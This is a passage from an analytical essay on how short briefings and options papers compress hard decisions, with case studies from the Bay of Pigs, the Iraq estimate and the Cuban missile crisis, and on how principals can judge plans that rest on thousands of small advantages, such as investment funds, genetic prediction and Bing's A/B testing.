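### Straw men and single options

Kissinger came to distrust the options that departments offered. He writes that the typical department, if forced to present a choice, gives "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". A completely ignorant president could therefore satisfy every department by always choosing the second of three options.

The health authority's staff could do the same thing with hospitals. If they wanted Airfield, they could leave out Station Road, the only other good option, and present Airfield between Old Mill and a site the budget would never cover. Every figure in the paper could be accurate. The decision would look simple, and the authority would choose Airfield in a minute or two. It would lose 5 points by its own weights and never face the hard choice between a much shorter ambulance journey and a larger hospital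 that opens sooner.

The 1969 paper doesn't fit Kissinger's description. Its middle option for biological weapons, keeping only incapacitants, was probably the weakest. The National Security Council staff wrote in a summary that incapacitants had no apparent value for retaliation. The Joint Chiefs wanted the first option, and most of the others at the meeting wanted some form of the third. Rigging a paper is harder when several agencies with different preferences have to agree on its wording.

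Kissinger was also not a neutral witness. Under the options system, his own staff screened what the agencies sent, so a president who distrusted the departments had to rely more on him.

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), several years before Kissinger's memoir appeared. He wanted presidents to turn conflicts between agencies into an organized debate. Somebody has to make sure that every interesting option has an advocate and that weaker advocates get the staff and information they need, and also watch for breakdowns in the process. George identified nine kinds of breakdown from past American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens's thesis on the Carter years, describes the debate as taking place in front of the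 president.

George gave the job of "custodian" to the national security adviser, provided the adviser did not also recommend policies, speak for the administration in public or carry out decisions. Someone who favors one option will find it hard to referee fairly. In November 1969, Kissinger ran the review and also sent Nixon his recommendations.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but said little about how anyone would get enough leverage to perform it. An adviser who never recommends anything may soon have little influence with the president, and the departments then have less reason to obey the rules of the debate.

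Decision-makers often have nothing to debate because nobody has looked for a second option. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions by managers in American and Canadian organizations, about a quarter of them public agencies. He interviewed participants and followed each decision for two years. Managers developed multiple options in fewer than 20 percent of cases. In 63 percent, they started with a ready-made idea or a quick diagnosis of a problem and kept to the solution it suggested.

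An air-conditioning company accepted another firm's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to make a crucial part. The chief executive never looked for a different way to heat and cool homes efficiently. A memo on the project could have been short and clear at any point in those years, because the only choice considered was whether to continue.

Decisions with multiple options succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the rest. But Nutt mainly counted a decision as a success if the organization put it into effect and kept to it. By that measure, a completed merger was a success even if the shareholders later regretted it. Managers who develop several options may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The study is much better evidence of how rarely managers look for alternatives than of how much they would gain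 by looking.

Bond and colleagues cite Nutt's earlier paper, *How decision makers evaluate alternatives and the influence of complexity* (1998), when discussing firms that use too few criteria. That paper has a different limitation, because it measured the complexity of 317 strategic decisions partly by how many alternatives and criteria the managers had considered. By those two counts, a decision with forty important attributes would look simple if the manager had considered only two of them.

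### Why the files are better evidence than the memo

Presidents and large companies routinely act on short documents. But when the format fixes a paper's length in advance, that length is little evidence of how many attributes mattered. If staffs free to write as much as they liked still wrote six pages, that would be some evidence that there wasn't much more to say.

The files behind a memo are more useful than the memo itself, because they show what officials left out or combined. The files from 1969 suggest that the choice on biological weapons really was fairly simple. Of the agencies at the Review Group meeting, only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full capability, and many of the considerations favored the same choice.

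The decision on chemical weapons was harder, and the agencies took at least four positions. Laird wanted to destroy the old mustard and phosgene gas, stop producing other lethal agents, and develop binary weapons, which mix two less dangerous chemicals to make a lethal one. The State Department would probably agree but wanted a separate presidential decision before any binary weapons were produced. The Joint Chiefs wanted enough lethal chemicals to retaliate on a large scale. The arms control agency wanted to keep a lethal capability until the prospects for binary weapons and for arms control were clearer. Yet each subject got one heading, so a reader could not tell from the headings that one choice was harder than the other.

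A government could test how much the last stage of narrowing, from the full files to the memo, affects the president's choice. It could give the full files to a second team with the same priorities and count how often that team chose a different option from the one the president chose using the memo. This test would not reveal what every agency had missed, because even complete files contain only the options and considerations that someone in the government thought of.

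### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The institutions that support this kind of narrowing have changed recently. The Cipher Brief's *The President's Daily Brief* reports that in May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, decided to move assembly of the Daily Brief from the CIA to her own office. She also moved the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

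Gabbard had just fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. According to Just Security, the firings came within days of the release of a council assessment that did not support the administration's position on a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said the two officials had been politicizing intelligence. Either way, analysts have less reason to report an unwelcome judgment if they think they could be fired for it, and Directive 203 relies on them to report such judgments. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Jay Clayton now holds Gabbard's former post and also took over the White House's work on AI in October 2026.

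AI systems have also begun to write the reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement. He expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Their tasks would include drafting key judgments and testing conclusions, although Ellis said humans would still make the key decisions. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the same trend at the Defense Department, where 1.5 million people use the department's AI tool. In a June memo, the president told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

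Handing the drafting of key judgments to AI would be a significant step, because whoever writes them largely decides what a busy reader will see. Kissinger's committee had 90 minutes for 11 issues, or about eight minutes each. The rivalry between agencies could also weaken if they all draft with the same model, since copies of one model will tend to miss the same things. But AI could make it much easier to argue for an option that the staff had dropped, or to answer a president's questions about the full file.

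## Decisions that turned on what the briefing left out

Governments seldom test whether a short memo changed a leader's choice. Inquiries into decisions that went badly are a rough substitute, because investigators can compare what leaders heard beforehand with what later proved decisive.

A briefing can mislead a principal in three ways. The health authority's staff might leave out an attribute, such as the risk that a new hospital will flood nearby houses. They might forecast that the hospital will open in four years when it will take nine. Or they might never mention Station Road, the best site. Only the missing attribute counts directly against the claim that a few tradeoffs decide most choices. With a wrong forecast, the principal may be weighing the right tradeoff with the wrong numbers. With a missing option, the choice among the listed plans may be easy, but the briefing omits a better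 one.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles recruited and trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them in less than three days.

President John F. Kennedy had mostly been weighing the plan's chance of success against how visible the American role would be. He understood this tradeoff and was willing to accept a lower chance of success for a quieter landing, but he never got a clear account of how much lower it would be.

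Kennedy had asked the military to review the CIA's plan, and on February 3 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that the committee that studied the plan, under General David Gray, was somewhat pessimistic. The Chiefs toned down its doubts because they thought it improper to volunteer opinions on a CIA operation. Gray later said the committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good".

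The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman said in a talk that "a fair chance" stood for three chances in ten, according to Hamilton College's summary, *Confronting the Fog of War*. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when participants in a forecasting workshop wrote down what the phrase meant to them, their answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2014) reports that senior officials repeatedly cited the Chiefs' judgment in the following weeks. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, was more optimistic than the Chiefs. In a paper quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, he gave the exiles "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least starting a damaging civil war.

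The Chiefs' full evaluation, which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, has many more conditions. The air attacks should succeed if they surprised Castro and if the CIA was right about Cuban air defenses. Supplies would run short against even moderate, determined resistance. Without a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually crush the landing force. According to an annex, the air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets. The Cubans had a few armed T-33 jet trainers, which later shot down some of the exiles' bombers.

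Three officers then visited the exiles' training camp and put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. They said the attack would fail without surprise, because a single armed plane could sink most of the ships. Together, these judgments implied that the chance of success was no more than 15 percent, half of Friedman's 30 percent. The Chiefs nevertheless wrote in March that the plan could be expected to succeed at first. The officers were wrong about surprise, since the landing did catch Castro's forces off guard, but they were right about the danger from planes.

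All these estimates were for a landing near the town of Trinidad. On March 11 Kennedy rejected that plan as too "spectacular", and within days the CIA proposed three other sites. According to testimony in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the Chiefs spent about an hour on them. They judged the Bay of Pigs the best of the three but still preferred Trinidad. Kennedy knew that the new site would be quieter, but apparently nobody told him that the Chiefs thought it less likely to work.

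### The exiles' way out, the uprising and the air strikes

Kennedy and his advisers believed that if the exiles lost the beachhead, they could carry on as guerrillas, so a disastrous defeat seemed very unlikely. That fallback was plausible at Trinidad, which was close to mountains where guerrillas were already fighting. But swamps surround the Bay of Pigs, and the mountains were 80 miles away. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. The State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* adds that the brigade never trained as a guerrilla force, although its officers and earliest recruits had. Planners discussed the fallback only with senior commanders, partly to avoid "defeatist talk".

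The Chiefs wrote twice that the plan's success depended on an uprising, and Kennedy pressed Bissell about it. Bissell replied that a quarter of Cubans would actively support the exiles. But the CIA had estimated that a quarter would support a force that had already established a stronghold. The Chiefs thought the exiles couldn't keep a stronghold indefinitely without an uprising, so a lasting stronghold and an uprising each depended on the other.

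Nobody gave the Chiefs a formal estimate of how likely an uprising was. After the defeat, CIA officials said they had expected that the exiles would have to hold the beachhead for about a week before enough Cubans joined them. The CIA's inspector general concluded that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans would join in significant numbers, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

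The air strikes show more directly how a principal can make a bad trade without knowing it. In January Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the military side of the project, wrote that the CIA would be "courting disaster" unless it destroyed or disabled Castro's planes before the ships arrived. The State Department objected that early strikes would reveal the American role. The planners compromised on a small raid two days before the landing and another at dawn on landing day. The first raid destroyed only five planes for certain.

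At about 9:30 on the night before the landing, Kennedy's national security adviser called the CIA to cancel the dawn raid. Bissell and another CIA official went to Secretary of State Dean Rusk to protest, but he decided the strikes were important but not vital. Rusk offered to let them telephone Kennedy, and they declined. The next morning a Cuban plane sank a freighter carrying ten days' supply of ammunition, and the other ships fled. The exiles ran out of ammunition and surrendered two days later.

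Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead an inquiry. In *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy*, which the State Department later published, Taylor's group traced the defeat to the lack of ammunition. The group thought the dawn raid was canceled mainly because of worry about a debate at the United Nations, but also because the air plan hadn't been made clear to Kennedy and Rusk. The raid might not have saved the operation. Taylor's narrative in the State Department collection says that even with control of the air, the exiles probably couldn't have held out for long without an uprising or open American help. Two of the group's four members thought the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion.

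Most of these errors concern the chance of success, which was on everyone's list of attributes. Kennedy needed a better forecast, updated when the plan changed, more than he needed a longer list.

The government also neglected some options. In January the Chiefs had recommended studying several courses of action, with increasing degrees of American involvement, but the recommendation apparently got lost in the change of administration. Taylor's group later concluded that by about November 1960 officials should have recognized that they couldn't keep the operation secret. They could then have put the Defense Department in charge of the landing or abandoned it.

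The briefing may also have left out one factor, how much a failed invasion would help Castro. Senior officials had assumed that even a failed landing would accomplish something, because the survivors would strengthen the resistance. Che Guevara, one of Castro's closest colleagues, later thanked a White House aide for the invasion, calling it a great political victory that had allowed the Cuban government to consolidate its position.

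### Four versions of the Iraq estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. In September 2002, during the debate over war with Iraq, members of Congress asked for one on Iraq's weapons. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a later Senate report, describes how the agencies finished it in about three weeks.

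One of the main disagreements was about high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. Intelligence officials at the State and Energy Departments thought that conventional weapons were a more likely use. Four documents handled the agencies' disagreements in different ways:

| Document | Length | What remained of the disagreements |
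|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | About 90 pages | The agencies' separate positions, with many qualifications |
| Key judgments | A few pages | The majority view, a note on the Energy Department's position, and the State Department's alternative view at the end |
| President's summary | 1 page | The State and Energy Departments' view of the tubes |
| Public paper | 28 pages | Key dissents and caveats omitted |

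The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted the broader case, writing in a dissent quoted by the Carnegie Endowment that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department disagreed with the majority about the tubes, but the Australian Parliament's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows that it agreed Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

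The public paper was 28 times as long as the president's summary but still left out important dissents. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that a Senate committee found the public paper also overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's stockpiles and in one place added threatening language that was not in the classified version. Members of Congress had pressed the CIA to release more of the estimate, according to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*.

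President George W. Bush did receive the warning about the tubes. Waas (2006) reports in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that the one-page summary went directly to him in early October. Three months later, according to Mother Jones, he still announced in the State of the Union speech that Iraq was buying tubes to build a nuclear weapon. Including a dissent in a briefing therefore doesn't ensure that the decision-maker will weigh it.

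Even a president who took every dissent seriously would probably have believed the estimate's most important error. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) begins with the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. The State Department's main dissent was about nuclear weapons. The agencies also wrote that they were seeing only part of Iraq's programs because Iraq was hiding the rest. Anyone who believes that can easily treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

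This was another wrong forecast about an attribute on the list. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's conclusion that the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. Correcting them would have required checking the quality of the raw reports, not just writing a longer briefing.

It is less clear that the decision to go to war depended on the estimate. The National Security Archive points to a July 2002 draft of the public paper, written before anyone in Congress had asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. If the administration had already decided to go to war, the case is better evidence of how caveats disappear than of what led to that decision.

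### Troop numbers in Afghanistan

In the fall of 2009 President Barack Obama and his advisers spent about three months reviewing the war in Afghanistan. They discussed al-Qaeda, Pakistan and the Afghan government, but much of the argument was about how many more troops to send. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, wanted about 40,000. In December Obama announced he would send 30,000 and said they would begin to come home in July 2011.

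The number of troops mattered mainly for what they might achieve, although sending more also meant spending more money and losing more lives, which matter in themselves. What they could achieve depended heavily on whether the Afghan government could win public support and whether the Taliban could keep using bases in Pakistan. Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador, warned Washington about both problems in November 2009.

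A comparison can easily leave out a problem that all the options share. If Pakistan shelters the Taliban whether the president sends 10,000 troops or 40,000, the shelter seems to affect both options equally, so someone using the even-swaps method would ignore it. But a shared problem can still make every option fail. It can also change how much the extra 30,000 troops would accomplish, and then it affects the comparison too.

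After the Afghan government fell in 2021, the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction concluded that the United States had set unrealistic timelines, built institutions that Afghans couldn't sustain and struggled to form a coherent strategy. In a later assessment of why the Afghan army collapsed, the inspector general gave the most weight to the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, on whom the army depended. These findings suggest that the forecast of what Afghans could take over, and when, mattered more than the difference between 30,000 and 40,000 troops. They don't show that a different choice in 2009 would have worked. Vice President Joe Biden did offer a real alternative in the 2009 review, a narrower mission against al-Qaeda.

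### Blockade or air strike

A short list worked much better in October 1962, when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers soon focused on two main options. An air strike might destroy the missiles quickly, but it could miss some and would probably kill Soviet soldiers, and an invasion might have to follow. A naval blockade was less likely to start a war, but it would not remove the missiles already on the island. Kennedy announced a blockade on October 22, and six days later the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles.

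The advisers had several days to compare the options in secret, whereas the Chiefs had spent an hour on the alternatives to Trinidad. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later recalled that separate groups wrote up the case for each option, then exchanged and criticized each other's papers. The president stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. He also questioned the air force general who would have run the strike, and the general could not promise to destroy every missile. In 1961 nobody had given the president such a direct answer about the uprising or the planes.

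American analysts spotted short-range Luna missiles in Cuba on October 25, but the advisers did not know that nuclear warheads for them were already on the island. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, US policymakers learned this only in 1992. American troops who invaded could have come under nuclear attack.

Kennedy's choice was still sound because the missing fact was another reason to avoid an invasion. The blockade also left the air strike available, and a strike could not have been undone. A principal who suspects that a briefing is incomplete has good reason to prefer a plan that leaves other plans open.

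### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Governments investigate failures far more often than successes, so a collection of inquiries can't show how often short briefings mislead. Suppose leaders make 100 decisions, 30 of them based on briefings that omit something serious. Ten of those 30 go badly, the other 90 decisions turn out well, and only the ten failures lead to inquiries. Someone who read every inquiry would find a serious omission in all ten cases, although only 30 percent of the briefings had one and most of the omissions did no visible harm.

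Investigators also know the outcome. Officials usually raise many worries before a large operation, and most come to nothing. Afterward, investigators can easily pick out the one that mattered and wonder why nobody listened.

The Soviet warheads missing from Kennedy's briefings in 1962 were potentially far more dangerous than anything his advisers overlooked at the Bay of Pigs. If he had ordered an invasion of Cuba and Soviet troops had used them, any inquiry would have treated them as a central fact. Because he chose the blockade, American policymakers did not learn about them for 30 years.

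## Strategies that work through many small advantages

General Taylor's group could trace the defeat at the Bay of Pigs to a shortage of ammunition and a few surviving planes. Other plans succeed or fail for thousands of reasons, each too small to appear in a briefing. These plans are the best counterexamples to the idea that a principal can learn from a short explanation why a plan should work.

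If a plan's value is the sum of n equal contributions, any k of them account for k/n of it. Three contributions out of ten account for 30 percent of the value, but three out of 2,500 account for only about 0.1 percent. Explaining half the value of the larger plan would require listing 1,250 contributions.

### A fund with 2,500 bets

An active investment fund tries to beat a benchmark, such as a stock index, by holding more of some shares and less of others. Its *information ratio* is its average yearly return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In 1989 Richard Grinold published a formula for this ratio, the "fundamental law of active management". Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues IV*, call it one of the most widely cited and most misused formulas in investment:

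information ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets a year)

Skill here means the correlation between the fund's forecasts and the returns that follow. With a skill of 0.02 and 2,500 bets, the ratio is 0.02 × √2,500, or 1.0.

If forecasts and returns follow bell curves, a skill of 0.02 means the fund gets the direction right only about 50.6 percent of the time (½ + arcsin(0.02)/π). In an average year it is right 1,266 times and wrong 1,234 times, yet it beats the benchmark in about 84 percent of years.

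To see why, suppose the fund bets more when its forecasts are stronger. In units where the payoff from one bet has a standard deviation of 1, the average payoff is then 0.02, so 2,500 bets earn 50 on average. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of bets. For 2,500 bets, it is also 50.

| Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Chance of beating the benchmark in a year |
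|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 84% |

A manager who explained 25 of the bets in detail would be describing a fund that does only slightly better than a coin toss.

This result depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the payoffs of every pair of bets had a correlation of just 0.01, the ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.2, and adding more bets could never raise it above 0.2. *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) finds a similar ceiling for funds whose bets depend on shared factors, influences that move many shares at once. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends estimating the ratio instead as the fund's average skill divided by the standard deviation of its skill over time. If skill varied only because of luck in 2,500 independent bets, that standard deviation would be 0.02 and the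 ratio would still be 1.0. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the ratio would be 0.5.

These corrections make the fund less impressive but easier to explain. If 2,500 bets depend mostly on three shared factors, an investor can ask about those factors rather than each bet. Only a fund whose bets are independent has thousands of separate reasons for its success.

### Six economic datasets

Funds have a motive to diversify, so they may not be typical. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, looked for the same pattern in six datasets that economists had already studied. They asked whether the best predictions came from *sparse* models, which use a few predictors, or *dense* ones, which use many.

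Their model gives each predictor the same unknown probability of having any effect. Before seeing the data, they treated every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The model also shrinks the estimated effects toward zero, so it can include many weak predictors without fitting too many accidental patterns.

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Best-supported models |
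|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 30 predictors, but no definite list |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | All the predictors |
| Return on US stocks above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | All, by a slight margin |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate number, but no definite list |
| Changes in US states' murder rates | 284 | 576 | Very few predictors |
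| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All the predictors |

Only the murder-rate data clearly supported a short list of predictors. Apart from variables that the researchers always included, a squared income term appeared in the model 65 percent of the time, and the next most common predictor appeared about 10 percent of the time. For industrial production, different sets of about 30 predictors did similarly well, perhaps because many predictors contain the same information.

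Giannone and colleagues then tested the models on data they had not used for fitting. Limiting the models to five or ten predictors generally made the forecasts worse, except for murder rates. Averaging many small models usually gave better forecasts than relying on one.

The "illusion of sparsity" is the mistaken impression that a few predictors are enough, and simulations show one way it can arise. When all 100 predictors in a simulation had real effects, a popular selection method called the lasso usually kept far too few, discarding predictors that had small individual effects but were useful together. A planner that honestly tried to name the five factors behind a forecast could make the same mistake.

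The finding depends partly on the model's assumptions about effect sizes, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) examines how sensitive the finding is to them. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method could perform badly if the assumption is poor. However, the method recovered roughly the right number of predictors in simulations that violated the assumption, as long as the outcome was reasonably predictable.

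Whether a model is sparse also depends on how people describe it. If an outcome depends on a weighted average of 130 indicators, one could say it depends on 130 things or on one. Giannone and colleagues point out that an analyst can always construct such a combination after seeing the data. A planner could likewise reduce any plan to a single score, but the principal would learn little from the score unless it measured something they already cared about.

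### Twelve thousand variants for height

Human height depends on many more small contributions than these economic outcomes seem to. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined genetic data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs, that are associated with height. Earlier, smaller studies had found far fewer. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* cites the first 54 variants, and *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* cites the 180 known in 2010.

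| Variants | Share of the variation in height explained |
|---|---|
| 54 | About 5% |
| 180 | About 10% |
| 12,111 | About 40%, in people of European ancestry |

The variants contribute very unequally. 54 variants explain about an eighth as much of the variation in height as all 12,111 do, rather than the 0.4 percent expected if all contributed equally. But the 180 variants known in 2010 still explain only a quarter as much as the full set, and the others add roughly 0.0025 percent each. The full set is also incomplete, since *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* estimates that genetic differences account for about 74 percent of the variation.

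The variants associated with height cluster in about a fifth of the genome, often near genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. A geneticist could use this pattern to give a short, accurate account of the biology, but that account would not help anyone predict a particular child's height.

Measuring the child's height would help much more, since sex and height at age nine predicted height at 15 fairly well in Cantrell and colleagues' data. Height at nine reflects the combined effects of thousands of genetic variants, as well as the child's diet and health. So an outcome can have thousands of causes and still be easy to predict from two facts, if one of them is an earlier measurement of the outcome.

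### Small changes to a search engine

Staff at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, accumulate small advantages deliberately, whereas nobody chose the 12,111 variants that affect height. They rely on *A/B tests*, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that these tests identified dozens of changes a month that together raised revenue per search by 10 to 25 percent a year. If there were 30 such changes a month, the average one added between 0.03 and 0.06 percent.

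An average can hide a few very large successes. In 2012, a new way of displaying ad headlines raised Bing's revenue by 12 percent. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, report that such outliers account for a large share of Bing's gains. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their finding, from a related paper, that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the gains.

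Other companies may have fewer outliers. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) uses bell curves to describe the effects of changes in three Netflix programs, which makes very large successes rare. But fitting a bell curve to the effects doesn't show that they follow one.

Bing's success therefore has a shorter explanation than the number of changes suggests, although 2 percent of several thousand ideas is still dozens. Nobody could have given this explanation in advance. Managers considered the headline idea a low priority and left it untested for more than six months, and only about 10 to 20 percent of experiments at Bing and Google had positive results. At the start, a principal could have approved only Bing's method for finding improvements, because nobody could yet list the improvements themselves.

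Most of the improvements are too small for a test to confirm individually. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a typical idea changes Bing's key metric by around 0.003 percent, while an experiment with 20 million users has a standard error of about 0.022 percent. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take more than a billion users. As a result, some ideas look successful only by chance.

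### What the fund's investors need to know

Investors in the fund with 2,500 bets don't have to understand any of them. The bets are drivers, and the investors care about return, risk and fees. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes the information ratio as the best criterion for evaluating active investors.

Suppose the fund has an information ratio of 1.0, its annual excess return has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and it charges 1.5 percent a year. It then beats its benchmark by an average of 4 points a year before fees and 2.5 points after them. After fees, it trails the benchmark in just over one year in four. An investor can decide whether that is better than a cheap index fund without knowing anything about the individual companies the fund invests in.

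The same reply works for many other plans that depend on thousands of factors. Microsoft's executives can judge Bing by its revenue and whether people keep using it, much as a chess program's evaluation reduces a whole position to one number. For ordinary funds, this reply largely answers the objection that nobody could list all the reasons they succeed.

It is a weaker answer if the steps also cause harms that none of the principal's attributes cover, or if the principal has no good reason to believe the forecasts.

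### Small harms that add up

Small harms accumulate the same way a fund's small advantages do. Suppose a plan has 2,500 independent steps, and each does an average harm of 0.06 standard deviations to something nobody is measuring. A single step does harm about 52 percent of the time, which is hard to tell from chance, but the plan as a whole does net harm 99.9 percent of the time.

Delays were a harm of this kind at Bing. Kohavi and Thomke report that every extra 100 milliseconds in showing results cost 0.6 percent of revenue, or about $18 million a year. To keep small delays from adding up, the team held back any feature that slowed the results by more than a few milliseconds until it had found a way to save time elsewhere. But fifty features that each added two milliseconds could all have passed this test and together cost the full $18 million a year, so somebody also had to track the total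 delay.

Bing's engineers could measure delay, but *Seesaw Experimentation* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2024) models a company that measures only some of the effects of its changes. The company cares equally about two things, such as revenue and user satisfaction, but tests each new idea on just one of them. It adopts every idea that improves the one it tests, yet its overall performance can steadily decline.

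For example, suppose the average idea is harmful by one standard deviation on both dimensions and the two effects are uncorrelated. The effects in this table are in standard deviations:

| Rule for adopting an idea | Adopted out of 1,000 | Average effect where tested | Average effect elsewhere | Net effect of each adopted idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 159 | +0.53 | −1.00 | −0.47 |
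| Improvement above 1.00 | 23 | +1.37 | −1.00 | +0.37 |

Li and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum improvement, as in the second row. In their model, the best minimum equals the expected harm elsewhere. To set it, the company has to know roughly how large that harm is, so it must measure the neglected dimension at least some of the time.

An outright decline may be unusual in practice. In Azevedo and colleagues' data from Bing, the average idea was harmful by only about 7 percent of a standard deviation. If ideas had the same average and spread on an unmeasured dimension, the model would predict a decline only if the correlation between measured and unmeasured effects were below −0.84. Li and colleagues also find that declines are less common when there are more outliers, as there are at Bing, but more common when a company cares about more dimensions. Even without a decline, unmeasured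 harms could still cancel much of the measured gain.

A principal can deal with many small harms of the same kind if somebody adds them up. Suppose a hospital adopts 500 improvements, and each takes ten seconds of every nurse's shift. Nobody would mention ten seconds in a briefing, but the total is 83 minutes a shift, which a health authority can easily weigh against the benefits.

The decision would be much harder if each of the 500 improvements caused a different small harm. One might slightly reduce patients' privacy, another might make the wards noisier, and a third might make it harder for relatives to visit. Nobody can add up these harms without deciding how much each one counts. The planner could group them under headings such as "patients' comfort", but it would then make many of the tradeoffs on the principal's behalf.

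The principal also has to choose the right totals to watch. Bing's long-term goals were a larger share of searches and more advertising revenue. Kohavi and Thomke point out that worse search results increase both in the short term, because users search again and click on more ads. *Introduction and Motivation* likewise warns that a company that looked only at revenue might plaster its site with ads. Bing's executives and analysts instead decided to aim for more visits and fewer searches per visit. They could judge the whole site by a few measures, but finding the right ones required people who understood the business. Microsoft's tests also track hundreds to thousands of other metrics to check for side effects.

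### Plans without a track record

An investor can check a fund's forecasts against its past returns, but this takes time. If a fund's true information ratio is R, after T years its average excess return will typically be R × √T standard errors above zero. Reaching two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, takes 4 years if the ratio is 1.0, 16 years if it is 0.5, and 100 years if it is 0.2.

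Choosing the fund with the best record makes luck a bigger problem. Among 1,000 funds with no skill, the best four-year record will average about 3.2 standard errors above zero. That fund will appear to have an information ratio of 1.6, higher than that of the skilful fund with 2,500 bets. Azevedo and colleagues describe the same problem in A/B tests and recommend reducing the estimated effects to allow for it.

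A new plan has no track record of its own. Suppose a planner asks the health authority to approve a reorganisation with 2,000 small steps that should cut waiting times by a fifth. The authority understands waiting times, but if the steps contribute equally, checking the 20 that look most important would cover only 1 percent of the reasons to expect the improvement.

The authority would learn more by checking a random sample. If 90 out of 100 randomly chosen steps rest on correct facts, probably about 84 to 96 percent of all the steps do. This works for facts an inspector can confirm, such as whether a clinic has the staff the plan assumes, but it works badly for slight advantages. An auditor who only counted right and wrong forecasts would need nearly 25,000 of the fund's bets to distinguish a success rate of 50.6 percent from one of 50 percent by two standard errors. A random sample could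 also miss a harm that appears only when many steps happen together.

A trial of the whole plan in one hospital would catch some of these combined effects and give the authority a short track record, much as Bing tests its changes on some users first. But the results might not apply elsewhere. The 12,111 variants explain about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20 percent among people of other ancestries. Yengo and colleagues found that the variants have similar effects in all these groups. They think the variants predict height less accurately in the other groups mainly because the groups differ in how common the variants are and in which nearby variants people tend to inherit with them. Checking the variants' effects one by one would have revealed little of this problem.

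## What is known from systems that already outperform people

A few AI systems already do particular jobs better than any person. In chess and mathematics, people have accepted such systems' work without understanding it, because they had agreed beforehand on what would count as success. It is less clear how far the systems' judgments reduce to terms people know.

### Stockfish with and without named terms

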